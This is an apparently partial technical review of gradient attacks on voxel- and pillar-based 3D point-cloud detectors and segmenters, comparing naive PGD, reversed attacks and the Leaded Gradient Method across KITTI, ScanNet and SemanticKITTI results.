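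The two points illustrate this as well. With a budget of 5 mm, a single 5 mm step ends with a mean of 0.025 in the first voxel. Five steps of 1 mm give 0.035, 0.022, 0.023, 0.024 and 0.025, and ten steps of 0.5 mm also end at 0.025. Moving both points by the same amount can raise the mean to just under 0.036, slightly before the 2 mm mark, but all three attacks go past that position. Once one point has left the first voxel, the gradient still points towards a larger mean there, so the attack pushes the remaining point forward and nothing draws the other point back. Tao and colleagues note more generally that once an attack has crossed a jump, later iterations may not easily get back.

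With small steps, an attacker can detect the jump by checking the loss after each step, and could reject the one that took the mean from 0.035 to 0.022. The PGD update described earlier accepts every step. But rejecting every crossing confines each point to its original voxel. In a 5 cm voxel, a uniformly distributed point can move only 2.5 cm on average in a given direction along an axis before it reaches the edge, and a larger budget does not increase that distance.

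## What happens when a standard gradient attack is run unchanged?

The version of SECOND with 5 × 5 × 10 cm voxels and mean voxel features reaches 69.64% mAP on the clean KITTI validation scans. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with the 40-step PGD update described earlier. The results, from 2022 and 2023, concern the detectors of that time.

A gradient attack run with no code changes can fail before its first step. OpenPCDet, the open-source toolkit used in these experiments, includes a mean-feature encoder called DynamicMeanVFE that runs with gradient recording switched off. Averaging has no weights to train, so ordinary training does not need the gradient. On their code page, Zhang and colleagues tell users to disable the line that switches off recording before attacking a model with this encoder. Anyone who misses the instruction gets no gradient through the encoder and could mistake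 the attack's failure for robustness.

### With and without re-voxelisation

Even with a working gradient, the attacker must decide whether to sort the moved points into voxels again (re-voxelisation). Zhang and colleagues tried both options, as well as re-voxelisation with the direction of every step reversed. The mAP ratios, in percent, were as follows.

| PGD attack on SECOND | 0.5 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm |
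|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original voxels kept | 99.98 | 99.60 | 99.47 | 99.35 | 99.20 | 98.63 |
| Re-voxelised | 99.63 | 101.26 | 99.71 | 101.78 | 103.19 | 93.77 |
| Re-voxelised, direction reversed | 99.58 | 97.67 | 95.12 | 91.95 | 85.74 | 70.80 |

If the points move but their voxel assignments stay fixed, the attack does almost nothing. With a 10 cm budget, twice the width of a voxel, SECOND loses about one point of mAP. This version of the attack isolates the part of the loss that the gradient describes, which is evidently small. This is probably because the mean features are absolute coordinates in a scene some 70 m deep, so a 10 cm shift changes them by a tiny fraction of their range.

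With re-voxelisation, the attack seems to help the detector. At 7 cm, the ratio of 103.19% corresponds to a mAP of 71.9%, 2.2 points above the clean value. The mAP falls noticeably only at 10 cm, to 65.3%. The ratios rise and fall between the smaller budgets, and Zhang and colleagues give one value per setting, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Single-step and momentum versions of the attack also raise the ratio above 102% at 5 cm. The failure of the attack is therefore well supported, but the improvement in detection is less certain.

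Reversing the attack's direction lowers the mAP to 49.3% at 10 cm, even though the reversed attack moves each point in the direction that, according to the gradient, should reduce the detector's error. The gap between the two directions widens as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues say they tried the reversal after seeing the normal attack improve detection. They observed similar results on Voxel R-CNN and on Part-A², another two-stage voxel detector, and used re-voxelisation with reversal in their later experiments. The 70.80% figure for SECOND in their comparisons therefore comes from an attack whose direction they chose by trying both, which an attacker with access to the detector could also do.

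### Can voxel boundaries explain the reversal?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that re-voxelisation disrupts the unnatural pattern the attack puts into the points. This would explain why the normal attack is weak, but not why the reversed one is strong. If re-voxelisation only scrambled the pattern, both attacks should do about the same damage. The difference means the gradient still carries information about direction, but with the wrong sign.

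Part of the difference may come from the penalty on large displacements. In the normal attack, this penalty pulls points back towards their original positions. Reversing the whole gradient makes it push them away instead, so the points may use more of their budget. But the difference also appears in the single-step attack, which starts from the original positions, so there is no displacement to penalise. With a 10 cm budget, a single step leaves a ratio of 91.58% with the normal gradient and 83.03% with the reversed gradient.

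The single-step result also rules out outdated gradients from earlier steps as the cause of the reversal. The single-step attack computes its gradient on the clean scan, where every point is still in its correct voxel, and one finite step is enough to produce the reversal.

The two-point example from the previous section explains some of this. A forward move of 5 mm lowers the mean instead of raising it as intended, which also lowers the loss and matches the apparent improvement in SECOND. However, a backward move of 5 mm crosses no boundary and also lowers the loss. A backward move of more than 20 mm pushes the other point out of the voxel, but the mean stays below its starting value. The example therefore shows how the forward attack can fail, but not why the reversed attack would succeed. In evenly filled voxels, boundary crossings only weaken the predicted change.

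The jumps in the means are probably too small to matter much. As long as a voxel remains occupied, re-voxelisation keeps its mean inside it, so the mean can change by at most 5 cm along each horizontal axis and 10 cm vertically. The attack without re-voxelisation shifts the means by up to 10 cm in the direction that the gradient indicates is most harmful, yet it lowers SECOND's mAP by only one point. Jumps of similar size therefore seem unlikely to lower it by 20 points.

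The remaining explanation is that the attack changes which voxels are occupied, and therefore where the network computes its convolutions. It is not known why these changes would work against the gradient. One hypothesis, which goes beyond what Zhang and colleagues propose, is that the gradient tends to spread an object's points over more voxels. The forward attack would then fill gaps in the object, while the reversed attack would gather the points into fewer voxels and open gaps. SECOND is sensitive to missing points, since deleting 2% of them, chosen by their gradients, lowers its ratio to 67.92%. Counting the occupied voxels on each object after a forward and a reversed step would test the hypothesis.

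### The effect of voxel size

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 10 cm attack on versions of SECOND with larger voxels, always with re-voxelisation. The values are again mAP ratios in percent.

| Voxel size (cm) | One step | One step, reversed | PGD | PGD, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 × 10 | 91.58 | 83.03 | 93.77 | 70.80 |
| 10 × 10 × 20 | 105.73 | 83.79 | 101.10 | 74.23 |
| 16 × 16 × 40 | 94.32 | 96.84 | 93.61 | 97.37 |
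| 20 × 20 × 40 | 88.64 | 103.23 | 89.55 | 101.78 |

Reversing the attack direction makes the attack much stronger with 5 and 10 cm voxels, but weaker with 16 and 20 cm voxels. With the largest voxels, the forward attack lowers the mAP and the reversed one raises it slightly, as expected from the gradient. A simple sign error in the attack code is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would affect all four grids in the same way.

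Zhang and colleagues argue that the forward attack becomes more effective as voxels grow, because points are less likely to leave a larger voxel and more of the attack's pattern therefore survives re-voxelisation. The PGD results support this only partly. The forward attack is weaker with 10 cm voxels than with 5 cm ones, then strengthens as voxels grow beyond 10 cm, and is almost equally strong at 5 and 16 cm. The reversed PGD attack weakens with each increase in voxel size.

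At first sight, the share of points that change voxel fits the results well. A 10 cm move along a horizontal axis always takes a point out of a 5 or 10 cm voxel, but does so only 62.5% of the time with 16 cm voxels and 50% with 20 cm voxels. The results change sign between the two smaller voxel sizes and the two larger ones.

The smaller budgets show that this cannot be the whole explanation. In the original grid, a 3 cm move takes 60% of points across a boundary if it is horizontal and 30% if it is vertical, close to the 50% and 25% for a 10 cm move in the coarsest grid. Yet reversal strengthens the 3 cm attack in the original grid, from 99.71% to 95.12% with PGD, and weakens the 10 cm attack in the coarsest grid.

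Two differences between these cases could matter. A 10 cm move changes the mean features about three times as much as a 3 cm move, so the part of the effect that the gradient describes is larger. The detectors also differ, because each grid size needs its own trained network. A detector trained on large voxels may rely more on their contents, because their positions reveal less about an object's shape. Attacking the 20 cm version with a range of budgets would help separate these explanations.

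### What do the other 39 steps add?

Recomputing the gradient after every step normally makes an attack stronger. Zhang and colleagues compared a single-step attack with PGD and with a 40-step attack that uses momentum, meaning that each step keeps part of the previous direction. These are the mAP ratios on KITTI, in percent, for a 10 cm budget.

| Detector | One step | 40 steps with momentum | PGD |
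|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | 90.38 | 92.20 | 80.24 |
| SECOND | 83.03 | 82.40 | 70.80 |
| PV-RCNN | 72.14 | 46.02 | 49.80 |
| PointPillars | 61.09 | 39.55 | 7.28 |
| 3DSSD | 59.05 | 22.27 | 19.07 |
| PointRCNN | 45.40 | 17.76 | 14.44 |

Replacing the one-step attack with 40 steps and momentum lowers the ratio by less than a point on SECOND, and makes the attack slightly weaker on Voxel R-CNN. On the other four detectors, the ratio falls by 21 to 37 points. PointRCNN and 3DSSD read the points directly, PV-RCNN keeps exact positions at its keypoints, and PointPillars receives the offsets of individual points. Recomputing the gradient at each step thus seems to help the attacker when the network has precise information about individual points, but hardly at all when it has only mean voxel features.

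PGD lowers SECOND's ratio by a further 11.6 points. Zhang and colleagues describe PGD as similar to the momentum attack except that it starts from a random displacement, so the random start may cause some of this drop. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) uses the same PGD update and draws the starting displacement along each axis uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. After clipping to the budget, this displacement averages 87% of $\epsilon$, or 8.7 cm for a 10 cm budget, before the attack computes any gradient.

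In the single-step attack on the original SECOND grid, the forward move lowers the mAP ratio by 8.4 points and the exact reverse move lowers it by 17.0. The average, 12.7, is a rough measure of the damage that does not depend on the sign. It is unclear how much of this damage random movement would also cause, so the comparison of forward and reversed attacks would need a further control, a purely random displacement of the same length. Points moved in an attack on PointRCNN bring SECOND down to 49.77%, so the budget allows more damage than SECOND's own gradient achieves.

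### Why PointPillars collapses

With a 10 cm budget, PGD lowers the mAP of PointPillars on KITTI from 67.22% to 4.90%, which is 7.28% of the original value. (The paper's text gives this ratio as 72.82%, which contradicts its tables.) On Waymo the mAP falls from 57.02% to 2.82%, while SECOND keeps 42.92% of an original 59.34%.

The attack does far more harm to PointPillars than to the other detector, even though it moves the points by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues measure the change in the scan by the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point to the nearest point in the other version of the scan. On KITTI, it is 0.0125 for both detectors.

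Zhang and colleagues considered three possible causes: the size of the pillars, the absence of 3D convolutions, and the features the network receives for each point. Pillar size made no consistent difference. Across widths from 8 to 20 cm, the ratio ranged from 1.76% to 7.53% with a 10 cm budget and from 13.68% to 33.80% with a 5 cm budget. Pillars 18 cm wide gave the lowest ratio in both cases. Changing the features had a much larger effect, as these mAP ratios under PGD show.

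| Input for each point | 5 cm budget | 10 cm budget |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute coordinates and intensity only | 83.77% | 64.25% |
| With offsets from the mean of the pillar's points | 49.65% | 25.24% |
| With offsets from the pillar's centre | 36.50% | 11.59% |
| With both kinds of offset | 32.86% | 7.28% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local offsets make PointPillars vulnerable. The table is also evidence against the missing 3D convolutions being the main cause, since all four versions lack them and one still keeps 64.25%. However, the table reports only ratios, without the clean mAP of each version, so it does not show how much accuracy a designer would lose by leaving the offsets out.

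As long as a point stays in its pillar, its offset from the centre is its coordinate minus a constant, so both have the same derivative and the offset gives the attacker no new direction to follow. The difference is probably one of scale. In a 16 cm pillar, the horizontal offset runs from −8 to 8 cm, so a 10 cm move covers more than half of its range, while the absolute coordinate runs over tens of metres. A network that uses the offsets has to respond strongly to changes of a few centimetres, and an attacker can exploit this. This would also explain why SECOND barely reacts when its mean features shift and its voxels stay fixed.

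The offsets also make it more surprising that frequent crossings do not protect PointPillars. When a point enters the next pillar, its offset from the centre jumps by a full pillar width against the direction of movement. The attacker's freedom to move points up or down without crossing a pillar boundary inside the scene does not alone explain the vulnerability, because the version without offsets allows the same movement and is much harder to attack.

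### Are shared gradients the main obstacle?

Individual gradients are probably not enough to make an attack strong. PointPillars without offsets is hard to attack even though each of its points receives its own gradient.

Some attacks may still need gradients that differ between points in the same pillar. One version of the network receives each point's offset from the mean of the points in its pillar. If an attacker moves all of these points by the same amount, the mean moves with them and the offsets do not change, provided that no point crosses into another pillar. To exploit the offsets, the attacker has to move the points differently from one another, which a shared gradient does not allow. The drop from 64.25% to 25.24% suggests that the attack found such movements.

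Comparing PointPillars without offsets (64.25%) with SECOND (70.80%) gives a rough idea of how much shared gradients matter. Both then use absolute coordinates and intensity, but only SECOND averages the points. The gap of 6.5 percentage points is small next to the 57 that the two kinds of offset account for, but this is only an indication because the networks differ in many other ways. A more direct test would make two separate changes to SECOND itself, adding the offset of each mean from the voxel's centre in one version and replacing the average with an encoder that processes each point in the other.

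### Later results

*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that leaves each detector in its own software environment and requests predictions and gradients from it. Its perturbation attack uses PGD with the same number of steps, step size and kind of budget. The mAP ratios on KITTI are close to the earlier ones.

| Detector | Study | 5 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
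| SECOND | Zhang and colleagues, reversed | 91.95% | 85.74% | 70.80% |
| SECOND | Gkillas and colleagues | 90.91% | 83.10% | 65.48% |
| PointPillars | Zhang and colleagues | 32.86% | 18.83% | 7.28% |
| PointPillars | Gkillas and colleagues | 33.02% | 19.56% | 10.59% |

The two detectors also differ on scans from the driving simulator CARLA, where a 10 cm budget leaves SECOND at 73.21% and PointPillars at 3.46%. The large difference therefore seems reliable, at least for this attack.

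Gkillas and colleagues define an attack that increases the detection loss, and mention neither a reversed direction nor re-voxelisation. Yet their SECOND results resemble those of Zhang and colleagues' reversed attack, not those of the forward one, which gave 101.78%, 103.19% and 93.77% at the same budgets. The published description does not settle whether Gkillas and colleagues also reversed the direction. If they did, the agreement is expected, and reused code or trained models could explain why the numbers are so close. If they did not, a forward attack on SECOND can work, and the reversal may depend on some detail of the earlier implementation.

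Gkillas and colleagues take their results as a sign that sparse voxel detectors are less sensitive to moved points than pillar encodings. The encoder experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a pillar network without local offsets came close to SECOND. The ranking also depends on the attack and the models. Chandorkar and colleagues used a different perturbation attack and some newer detectors, and found the voxel-based detectors more vulnerable than the pillar-based ones.

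## How can the jumps be replaced by something differentiable?

When a step in a network has no useful slope, an attacker can borrow the slope of a smooth function that gives similar values. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this idea into a general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the network exactly as built, rounding included, so the loss and all intermediate values are correct. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the derivative of the troublesome step $h$ with the derivative of a smooth stand-in $g$:

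$$\nabla_x F(h(x)) \approx J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z F(z)\big|_{z=h(x)} ,$$

where $F$ is the rest of the network, including the loss, and $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven appeared robust because their gradients were missing or misleading. BPDA and two related techniques broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

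One of the seven, thermometer encoding, resembles voxelisation. It turns a pixel's brightness $x$, a number between 0 and 1, into $l$ values that are each 0 or 1. Value $k$ is 1 if $x$ exceeds $k/l$, so it is constant except for a jump at that threshold. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp that is 0 below the threshold and rises with slope 1 above it. The designers' own attack had left the classifier with 50% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% with half that change and to 0% with the full change.

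### Why copying the gradient is not enough for a voxel index

The simplest replacement during back-propagation is the identity function, which passes the gradient through the step unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) named this the straight-through estimator. Bengio and colleagues wanted to train networks with gates that switch off large parts of the computation depending on the input, as empty voxels do in a sparse convolution. A gate outputs 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They credit the estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and warn that it is biased. Its estimate has the right sign for a single layer of gates, but is not guaranteed to for several layers.

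Attackers still use the identity for steps whose output is close to their input. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes BPDA as a popular attack on defences that clean an image with a generative model before classifying it. The attack usually treats the cleaning step as the identity.

Other steps need a better stand-in, and the choice can change the result. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) notes that the choice is not unique. In its experiments, test accuracy stayed below about 93% with an identity estimator in the hidden layer but exceeded 98% with a different estimator there.

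The identity has a more basic problem with voxelisation, because a sparse convolution uses the index $\lfloor p/v \rfloor$ only as an address to look up neighbouring voxels. An attacker could pretend that the index has slope $1/v$, but the loss has no derivative with respect to an address. The attacker first has to rewrite the network so that the point positions enter the calculation as numbers.

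### The term that the naive gradient drops

Tao and colleagues use occupancy to replace the jumps with something differentiable. They multiply an ordinary convolution by the occupancy $o_u$ of the output voxel, so the product rule gives a second term, $\partial o_u/\partial p$ times the output that voxel $u$ would have if it were active. A naive gradient attack drops this term.

Multiplying that output by the derivative of the loss with respect to it gives a first estimate of how much the loss would change if the voxel switched on. The factor $\partial o_u/\partial p$ gives the direction in which a point must move to switch the voxel on or off. The naive gradient provides neither for an empty voxel, because the ordinary term is multiplied by an occupancy of zero.

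Tao and colleagues call their attack the Leaded Gradient Method (LGM), because its gradient should lead the change in the network rather than lag behind it. They published it in the 2021 preprint on sparse convolution and again in the longer paper on adaptive networks, whose journal version appeared in 2024. The method changes only how the attacker computes the gradient, so any attack that takes gradient steps can use it.

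### Building soft occupancy

The remaining task is to give $\partial o_u/\partial p$ a useful value. Tao and colleagues split occupancy into two parts, a test of whether each point lies in the voxel and an "or" over the results for all the points, and they smooth both.

For a voxel with index $c$ and a point $p$, let $d_i = |c_i + 0.5 - p_i/v|$ be the distance from the voxel's centre along axis $i$, measured in voxels. The point is inside if all three distances are below 0.5. The smooth version of this test is a membership value between 0 and 1,

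$$r(c,p) = \prod_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\lambda\,(d_i-0.5)\big)} ,$$

in which each factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around the voxel boundary. A larger $\lambda$ makes the fall steeper. The smooth "or" gives the soft occupancy

$$\hat o(c) = 1 - \prod_n \big(1 - r(c,p_n)\big).$$

If any membership is close to 1, the product is close to 0 and the voxel counts as occupied.

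In one dimension, with voxel size 1 and $\lambda = 20$, a point's membership is 0.881 at 0.1 inside the boundary, 0.5 on the boundary, and 0.119 at 0.1 outside it. If one point lies 0.1 inside a voxel and another lies 0.1 outside, the voxel's soft occupancy is $1 - 0.119 \times 0.881 = 0.895$, whereas its hard occupancy is 1.

The slope of the membership is $\lambda r(1-r)$, which is 5 on the boundary, 2.1 at a distance of 0.1 on either side, and only 0.0009 at the voxel's centre. Points near a boundary are therefore pushed strongly, while points in the middle barely move. According to Tao and colleagues, this makes points move quickly into or out of a voxel instead of staying at its edge.

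Soft occupancy can also be interpreted as a probability. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows that using a sigmoid in place of a hard threshold approximates the true gradient of a network with random noise. Here, the noise would be a small jitter of each point. The sigmoid is then the probability that the jittered point lands on the inner side of the boundary, and the smooth "or" is the probability that at least one point lands in the voxel, if the points jitter independently. With $\lambda = 20$ and 2 cm voxels, the jitter has a standard deviation of 1.8 mm. The gradient therefore accounts for crossings a few millimetres away, which an exact derivative cannot.

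The gradient of soft occupancy can nearly vanish in crowded voxels, because the derivative with respect to one point contains the product of $1-r$ over all the others. A lone point 0.1 inside the boundary has a slope of 2.1, but if four more points lie at the same depth, the slope for each drops to 0.0004. Moving all five together would empty the voxel, but each derivative measures only the effect of moving one point while the others stay in place. Soft occupancy should therefore help most where voxels hold one or two points.

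### Soft occupancy in the forward pass

BPDA substitutes the smooth function only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. Tao and colleagues tried both options for occupancy and found the opposite, so LGM uses soft occupancy in both passes. LGM therefore computes its gradients on a smoothed copy of the target network.

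The difference may be explained by how closely each replacement matches the original function. With ten thresholds, thermometer encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into six ones and four zeros, while the ramp gives values from 0.56 down to 0.06 in place of the ones. A network behaves very differently when it receives those values instead of the real encoding. The sigmoid differs from hard occupancy by more than 0.12 only within a tenth of a voxel of the boundary, but in three dimensions about half of a voxel's volume lies that close to a face, so the match is far from exact. Tao and colleagues don't give figures for the two options.

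### Smooth voxel features

Soft occupancy determines whether a voxel takes part in the computation, but the voxel also needs features. For these, Tao and colleagues use an average weighted by membership:

$$\tilde f_c = \frac{\sum_n r(c,p_n)\, f_n}{\sum_n r(c,p_n)}, \qquad f_c = \hat o(c)\,\tilde f_c ,$$

where $f_n$ is the feature vector of point $n$. Even if the features contain only colour, moving a point now changes its weight, so its coordinates receive a gradient. The weights also differ from point to point, which ends the shared gradient, and they change gradually as a point crosses a boundary.

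In the earlier example, two points lie at 0.020 and 0.048 m in a voxel 0.05 m wide, and the loss grows with the first voxel's mean. The naive gradient is 0.5 for both points, so following it pushes the second point out of the voxel, and the mean falls because that point had the larger coordinate. With the smooth feature and $\lambda = 20$, the derivatives are 0.59 for the first point and −0.43 for the second. The negative value reflects the drop in the mean when the second point leaves.

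An attack that follows these derivatives in small steps, with a budget of 5 mm, moves the first point forward to 0.025 m and the second back slightly, to about 0.047 m. After ordinary voxelisation the mean is then 0.036 m, compared with 0.025 m for the naive attack and a maximum of just under 0.0375 m. The attack falls short of this maximum because the smoothed feature starts to decline before the second point reaches the boundary.

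The same weights also deal with the voxel labels, which can change as points move in and out. LGM maps the network's predictions for the voxels back to the points. It first divides each voxel's scores $\hat y_c$ by the soft occupancy, to undo the multiplication inside the network, and then averages over the voxels that the point could reach:

$$\hat y_n = \frac{\sum_c r(c,p_n)\,\hat y_c/\hat o(c)}{\sum_c r(c,p_n)} .$$

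The loss compares these scores with the labels of the points, which stay the same wherever the points go.

Occupancy has to be passed through the whole network along with the features, so Tao and colleagues also multiply the outputs of the other layers, including normalisation and pooling, by occupancy. Where a layer merges small voxels into a larger one, the smooth "or" combines their occupancies. Together, these changes address the four failures described earlier, though limits on the number of points per voxel would still cause jumps.

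### The cost of the extra voxels

An empty voxel can influence the gradient only if the attack computes what its output would be. Doing this for the whole grid would lose the savings of sparse convolution, and even restricting it to immediate neighbours would add up to 26 voxels for each occupied one. LGM therefore includes only voxels that a point could enter in the next attack step.

In their 2021 preprint, Tao and colleagues put the total at about 1.5 times the number of occupied voxels. In the 2024 article, they give an upper limit of 4 times that number, along with these measurements on ScanNet.

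| Budget | Voxels, naive | Voxels, LGM | Billions of operations, naive | Billions of operations, LGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 110,000 | 117,000 | 206 | 344 |
| 1 cm | 110,000 | 355,000 | 217 | 782 |
| 2 cm | 113,000 | 407,000 | 236 | 911 |
| 5 cm | 119,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 1,076 |

The sharp increase between 0.5 and 1 cm probably reflects a larger step size, since the article uses a different step for each budget and longer steps bring more voxels within reach. An attacker who prepares scans in advance can easily run four times the computation. The extra computation matters more for a defender who trains a network on attacked scans, because the attack has to run throughout training.

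Under the naive attack, the points also occupy more voxels as the budget grows. This fits the hypothesis that following the gradient spreads points over more voxels, although random movement could have the same effect.

### Which smoothing function works best?

LGM's sigmoid is one of several ways to smooth membership. Linear interpolation, also used in attacks with physical objects, sets $r = \prod_i (1-d_i)$. A radial basis function (RBF) sets $r = \exp(-\lVert d \rVert^2)$ for points inside the voxel and divides this by 26, the number of neighbouring voxels, for points outside. They compare as follows in one dimension.

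| Position of the point | Linear | RBF | Sigmoid, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 inside | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| On the boundary | 0.50 | jumps from 0.78 to 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 outside | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Tao and colleagues ran LGM with each function against MinkowskiNet on ScanNet, where its clean mIoU is 72.22%. The results below are in percent and include the naive attack for comparison.

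| Budget | Naive attack | LGM, linear | LGM, RBF | LGM, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 60.44 | 68.08 | 36.14 | 25.79 |
| 1 cm | 55.51 | 60.21 | 16.62 | 11.51 |
| 2 cm | 38.65 | 32.62 | 8.29 | 5.76 |
| 5 cm | 8.70 | 11.73 | 5.00 | 3.83 |

With linear interpolation, LGM is weaker than the naive attack at three of the four budgets, so adding the missing term does not help if the differentiable replacement is poor. Linear interpolation gives low memberships even to points well inside a voxel. A single point placed at random in a voxel gives an average soft occupancy of 0.42, compared with 0.81 for the sigmoid with $\lambda = 20$. Because LGM also uses these values in the forward pass, the linear version computes its gradients on a network with much weaker signals than the real one.

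The RBF is much better, though it still jumps at the boundary. Its values are close to hard occupancy on both sides, and its slope inside the voxel correctly reflects that a point moving away from the centre gets closer to leaving. However, a point just outside receives almost no gradient towards entering.

A steeper sigmoid imitates hard occupancy more closely, and Tao and colleagues conclude that closer imitation strengthens the attack. In their own tests of $\lambda$, this holds only up to a point, as these mIoU values on ScanNet show.

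| Budget | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 46.14 | 30.04 | 25.09 | 25.32 |
| 1 cm | 17.07 | 10.87 | 14.75 | 20.80 |
| 2 cm | 12.47 | 5.09 | 6.67 | 8.30 |
| 5 cm | 9.18 | 3.17 | 3.04 | 3.80 |

The likely reason is that a steep sigmoid affects only points very close to the boundary. At a quarter of a voxel from the boundary, the slope is 0.70 for $\lambda = 10$, 0.13 for $\lambda = 20$ and 0.002 for $\lambda = 40$. With a 1 cm budget and 2 cm voxels, a point can move half a voxel, so it can cross a boundary a quarter of a voxel away, but this crossing hardly affects the gradient if $\lambda$ is 40. With a 0.5 cm budget, fewer crossings are within reach, so a steep sigmoid does little harm.

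Tao and colleagues used this kind of search to pick the best $\lambda$ for each budget, so their main result at 1 cm, 10.87%, is slightly lower than the 11.51% in their comparison of functions. The 11.51% figure is repeated from the preprint.

### Results on indoor scans

The main experiments in the 2024 article test MinkowskiNet on 312 validation scans from ScanNet and one of the six areas of S3DIS, and Cylinder3D on the validation sequence of SemanticKITTI. Both attacks take 50 gradient steps on the indoor datasets and 30 on SemanticKITTI, with budgets in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. These are the mIoU values in percent.

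| Budget | ScanNet, naive | ScanNet, LGM | S3DIS, naive | S3DIS, LGM | SemanticKITTI, naive | SemanticKITTI, LGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.22 | 72.22 | 65.47 | 65.47 | 66.91 | 66.91 |
| 0.5 cm | 60.44 | 24.35 | 57.53 | 48.20 | 34.43 | 33.63 |
| 1 cm | 55.51 | 10.87 | 52.35 | 39.65 | 29.77 | 29.13 |
| 2 cm | 38.65 | 5.09 | 45.24 | 30.93 | 16.01 | 15.17 |
| 5 cm | 8.70 | 2.78 | 21.21 | 7.45 | 9.17 | 8.50 |

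On ScanNet, with a perturbation limit of 1 cm (half the width of a voxel), the naive attack lowers the mIoU by about 17 points and LGM lowers it by 61. According to Tao and colleagues, random shifts within the same limit lower it by only 2 points, so sensitivity to noise can't explain the difference.

The gap on S3DIS is smaller, at 12.7 points for a 1 cm budget. This is partly because the voxels there are 5 cm wide, so fewer points cross a boundary. Voxel size doesn't explain all of the difference, because when the budget equals the voxel size, the gap is still 34 points on ScanNet (2 cm) and 14 points on S3DIS (5 cm). The naive attack on S3DIS is also barely better than random shifts. In the preprint, random shifts of up to 5 cm leave a mIoU of 23.90%, and the naive attack leaves 21.21%.

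The damage varies a lot between classes. In the preprint's ScanNet results at 1 cm, LGM reduces the IoU of bookshelves from 80.7% to 1.1% and that of refrigerators from 62.1% to zero, but that of floors only from 94.8% to 85.6%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the least affected classes have distinctive overall shapes or locations, which small local shifts can't easily hide. Most of the floor in a scan can therefore still have the right label even when the mIoU is 11%.

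The comparison may overstate LGM's advantage for two reasons. In the preprint, the naive attack uses the loss on voxel labels, while LGM uses the loss on point labels, so the two attacks differ in more than the occupancy term. The naive attack also ran with the same step size, number of steps and $\lambda$ as LGM, which may not have suited it. Its scores on both indoor datasets are the same in the 2024 article as in the preprint, while LGM's scores on ScanNet improved. Better tuning would probably not close the 45-point gap on ScanNet, but it could close much of the gap on S3DIS.

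### Why does the advantage almost disappear on SemanticKITTI?

SemanticKITTI is the only one of the three datasets that comes from a LiDAR sensor on a car, and LGM gains less than one point there at every budget. The preprint had reported a clear advantage for LGM on this dataset. The two sets of results, again given as mIoU in percent, have three budgets in common.

| Budget | Naive, 2021 | LGM, 2021 | Naive, 2024 | LGM, 2024 |
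|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 36.93 | 31.16 | 29.77 | 29.13 |
| 2 cm | 25.61 | 19.93 | 16.01 | 15.17 |
| 5 cm | 10.94 | 7.28 | 9.17 | 8.50 |

In both papers, Tao and colleagues attribute the small advantage to the coordinates in SemanticKITTI's point features. This could explain why the gap was smaller than on ScanNet from the start, but not why it shrank from almost 6 points to less than 1 between the two papers, since the features include the coordinates in both.

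Better tuning is a more likely explanation for the change. For the 2024 article, Tao and colleagues tried a range of step sizes and kept the best for each budget. The naive attack became stronger at all three budgets, by 7.2 points at 1 cm and 9.6 at 2 cm. LGM improved by 2.0 and 4.8 points at those budgets and became slightly weaker at 5 cm. At 1 and 2 cm, the naive attack of 2024 is stronger than the LGM of 2021, so on this dataset changing the naive attack's settings strengthened it more than the leaded gradient had.

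The results on the single objects of ModelNet40 also suggest that coordinates in the features are not the whole explanation, because MinkowskiNet receives the coordinates there and LGM still helps. With a budget equal to the voxel size, classification accuracy is 64.06% under the naive attack and 55.15% under LGM. When Tao and colleagues added the leaded gradient to two existing point cloud attacks, accuracy fell from 72.57% to 55.92% with one and from 59.32% to 48.50% with the other. However, the naive attack's scores on ModelNet40 are also unchanged from the preprint, so tuning could account for some of the difference between it and LGM.

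Cylinder3D's large cells, which measure 10 cm in distance from the sensor and 19 cm in height, are another possible reason. A point that moves 1 cm along both of these axes has about a 15% chance of entering another cell, compared with 88% for a point that moves 1 cm along all three axes in ScanNet's 2 cm voxels. Fewer crossings mean fewer changes for LGM to account for. But the gap remains below one point even with a 5 cm budget, which is half a cell's size in distance, so large cells are unlikely to be the only cause.

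*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that if a model's gradients are sound, an attack with a substitute gradient, such as BPDA, should not beat one that uses the real gradient. By this reasoning, the near-tie on SemanticKITTI means that the naive gradient is already useful there. The results for random shifts support this, since shifts of 1 cm leave Cylinder3D at 64.71% in the preprint, far above its score under either attack. However, both attacks could miss the same weaknesses, so the near-tie does not show that the naive attack is close to the strongest possible one.

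### What the results mean for driving data

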